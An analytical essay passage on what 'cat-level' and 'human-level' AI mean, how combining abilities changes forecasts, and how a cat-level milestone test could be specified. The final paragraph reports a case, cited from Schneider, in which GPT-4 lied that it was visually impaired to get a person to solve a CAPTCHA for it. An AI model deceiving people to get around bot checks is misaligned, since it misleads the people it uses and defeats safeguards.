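LeCun thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching dog-level intelligence, not human-level, according to the summary of The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). But the hardest problem isn't necessarily the slowest to solve. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that a new idea can take five to thirty years to produce something real, as happened with deep learning. Once an idea works, it can spread very quickly. LeCun recalls that almost every speech recognition system on mobile phones used a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing that it worked better (LeCun and Manyika). The third premise is mainly a guess about when someone will find the right idea, and LeCun has founded a company on the belief that he already has a good candidate.

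Progress in one ability could also speed up another. A machine that is excellent at mathematics and programming but very bad at handling objects might help engineers build better robots. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly gives a reason to doubt that this would be fast. He uses "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Many problems need experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. Robots can do some of their practice in simulation, so how much the need for real experiments slows them down depends on how well simulated skills transfer to the real world.

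### A human, a cat and a machine

People who ask whether AI has reached cat level or human level *overall* need a way to combine abilities. Suppose a human, a cat and a machine each take an abstract task and a physical task, with these invented scores:

| | Abstract task | Physical task | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2 |
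| Machine | 20 | 1 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, puts the machine above the human. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, puts it between the cat and the human. The minimum, or lower score, puts it below the cat. The human beats the cat in every column because the human is better at both tasks.

The methods differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The arithmetic mean makes sense if the tasks are separate jobs and you can give the machine only the one it's good at. The minimum is better for a surgeon, who has to make the right decision and also hold the knife steady. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another.

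Even with the geometric mean, the order depends on how the tasks are weighted. The cat ranks above the machine if the physical task gets more than about 54 per cent of the weight, and the machine ranks above the human if that task gets less than about 23 per cent.

The choice of formula also changes the forecast of when the machine will match the human. Suppose the machine keeps improving at the abstract task while its physical score stays at 1. Its overall score matched the human's when its abstract score reached 19 if we use the arithmetic mean, will match it at 100 if we use the geometric mean, and will never match it if we use the minimum.

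Something similar happens with real scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, starts from another team's estimates of how GPT-4 and GPT-5 compare with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, such as mathematics and visual processing:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

Fourati's measure averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, which penalises weaknesses even more than the geometric mean does. Fourati argues that strengths shouldn't make up for a severe weakness, because a mind with no long-term memory, for example, isn't generally intelligent.

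GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean should also be zero. It is 16 per cent only because Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001 to keep the formula working. Replacing them with 0.01 would give about 40 per cent. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30 per cent, its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would jump to about 55 per cent. A forecaster extrapolating from geometric means could easily fail to predict such a jump.

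### Whether any weights are the right ones

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the choice of formula is as arbitrary as the choice of weights. They include formulas that give a low total to any system that fails badly at something important, as the geometric mean does.

They also question why the standard should be humans rather than apes, which presumably have general intelligence "despite being bad at spelling". Performance also depends on the environment. A language model on a server in the desert with no power would fail at every task, as would most people at the bottom of the sea.

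Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with mistakes few people would make. Critics often take image-recognition programs' mistakes on subtly altered pictures as proof that the programs don't understand anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. So a machine's failure at something a cat finds easy doesn't show that the machine is unintelligent. This doesn't necessarily refute the argument for long timelines, which only requires that the machine lack particular abilities.

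Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that AI may never go through a humanlike stage. She uses "strict AGI" for a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Even if engineers fixed all of today's chatbots' weaknesses, the chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" to qualify, because they can already write a ten-page paper in seconds. Engineers have no reason to remove a useful ability just to satisfy a definition. Schneider therefore thinks AI could go from today's uneven systems to superintelligence without ever being strict AGI, and warns that people waiting for a humanlike machine could miss what is happening.

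A strictly cat-level machine would behave just like a cat, so a language model would have to lose its ability to use language to qualify. "Cat-level" is useful only as a minimum, meaning at least as good as a cat at certain things.

A purpose can help us choose which abilities to count and how much weight to give them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Someone who wants a robot for a warehouse has a good reason to give physical skills a lot of weight, while someone who wants legal advice doesn't. Their purposes justify the different weights, though neither set measures intelligence as such.

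### Kelly's critique and the replies

Kelly went further and argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He challenged believers in a single scale to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a cat, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than us at other things.

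We can still learn something from a rough or partial ranking, even though nobody can put all eight of those animals in order. Great apes usually beat other primates on visual puzzles, and a language model's overall score predicts its results on most benchmarks fairly well.

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can still be clearly smarter than another. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton's CITP Blog, uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, so it makes sense to call them better players. A machine could be smarter than people in the same way. Its author expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, so there would be no single date at which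 AI became smarter than us.

Kelly doubts that any one machine will get that far, because engineers can't optimise everything at once. He expects a general-purpose mind, like a Swiss army knife, to do each job worse than a specialised tool. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every possible problem.

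But to overtake people, a general-purpose machine only has to do each job better than people do, not better than the best specialised machine. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because people also have to make trade-offs and human tasks are a tiny part of all possible problems. A general system can also pass a chess position to a chess program. Kelly accepts that machines as a group can outdo a person at physical feats such as running and lifting, and objects only that no single machine can do them all. That objection matters less if one system can use all the others.

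*Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, replies to Kelly that a machine doesn't have to outperform humans on every dimension to matter. Russell says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", whose survival depends on us. The claim about memory is doubtful, since people who practised the chimpanzee Ayumu's task matched his accuracy. But Russell could have made the same point with Kelly's squirrel, since squirrels' memory for acorns doesn't stop people from cutting down the forest.

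Russell's reply shows that even if intelligence has many dimensions, a mind can still surpass people at what matters. However, this depends on which abilities give one species or machine power over another. Language, planning and cooperation probably give more power than climbing does, though nobody has measured how much more.

### What a usable milestone needs

"Cat-level" is too vague to bet on. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a random kitchen. This is much clearer, but people could still argue about how long the machine may take or how many kitchens it can practise in.

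To settle such arguments in advance, researchers would have to specify at least five things. Here is one possible version for a cat:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Find food on a high shelf in an unfamiliar furnished room, get it down and return to the start |
| Body | A four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with cameras and microphones but no map |
| Prior training | Anything except the test rooms, as long as the developers publish what they used |
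| Learning budget | Ten attempts in each room, the same as the cats |
| Scoring | Match the success rate of the median cat, out of 20 adult pets, in at least eight of ten rooms |

Having a body matters because moving a symbol around a grid is a different task from jumping onto a shelf. A simulated version could also be a milestone, but it would need a different name.

Prior training is the hardest condition to make fair. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. A cat starts with the results of millions of years of evolution and may have spent years jumping on furniture, while a robot may start with a million hours of video. Nobody knows how to convert one kind of preparation into the other, so developers should at least disclose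 what training they used.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, so researchers have to decide whether to count time, attempts or energy. A simulated robot can make thousands of attempts in the time it takes a cat to make one, so it could learn a task in fewer hours than the cat but need far more attempts. Measuring energy would give a third result. Zador and colleagues say that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. 1,000 megawatt-hours would run a brain for about 5,700 years.

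The example scores each room separately, so an excellent result in one can't make up for total failure in the others. It also lets a robot pass if it climbs better than a cat, whereas the embodied Turing test requires the robot to be indistinguishable from a cat.

A robot that passed this test would be cat-level at fetching food from shelves. To call it cat-level in general, researchers would need to agree on a list of similar tests for other abilities, such as hunting, balancing and dealing with other cats. Even the single test would be useful, because if robots passed it within two years, the third premise of the argument for long timelines would look much weaker.

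### What "human-level" means for forecasts

Calling animal-level AI a milestone on the way to human level also requires a definition of human level, and by one definition AI has already reached it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence into three tiers. In Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, the first tier is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues find that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and don't think general intelligence requires the third.

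Other definitions give very different forecasts:

| What "human-level" means | Does it need a cat's physical skills? | What it implies for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert performance on intellectual tasks | No | It has already arrived |
| Matching a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities | Only some, such as vision | The date depends on how the abilities are combined |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Depends on how much of that work is physical | The date depends on the economy as well as on AI |
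| Having all human capabilities | Yes | It can't come before machines have the physical skills that people share with cats |
| Behaving just like a normal human on cognitive tasks | Not necessarily | It may never happen |

The third definition, OpenAI's, requires AI to outperform people at most work, measured by economic value. If desk work makes up 60 per cent of all work by value, and AI outperforms people at nine tenths of desk work, then it outperforms them at 54 per cent of the total and has reached human level without doing any physical work. If desk work makes up only half of the total, the same AI reaches 45 per cent and falls short.

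Goldfeder and colleagues point out another ambiguity, between being able to do a task and being able to learn it. A robot that can't fold laundry but could learn to in a week might count as human-level by the second standard but not the first. Either ability could come first. A machine might match humans at learning before anyone had trained it for most jobs, or companies might train machines for every job separately, at great expense, without ever building one that learns quickly.

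They would rather give up "human-level" as a goal and aim instead for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, and can also do useful things that people can't. This avoids treating humans as the model of general intelligence, but someone still has to decide what counts as important, so the problem of weights remains.

Whether a machine has the physical skills itself may not matter much for forecasts of danger. Schneider mentions a case in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the person that it was visually impaired. A machine that can't climb onto a shelf might likewise pay someone to climb for it.
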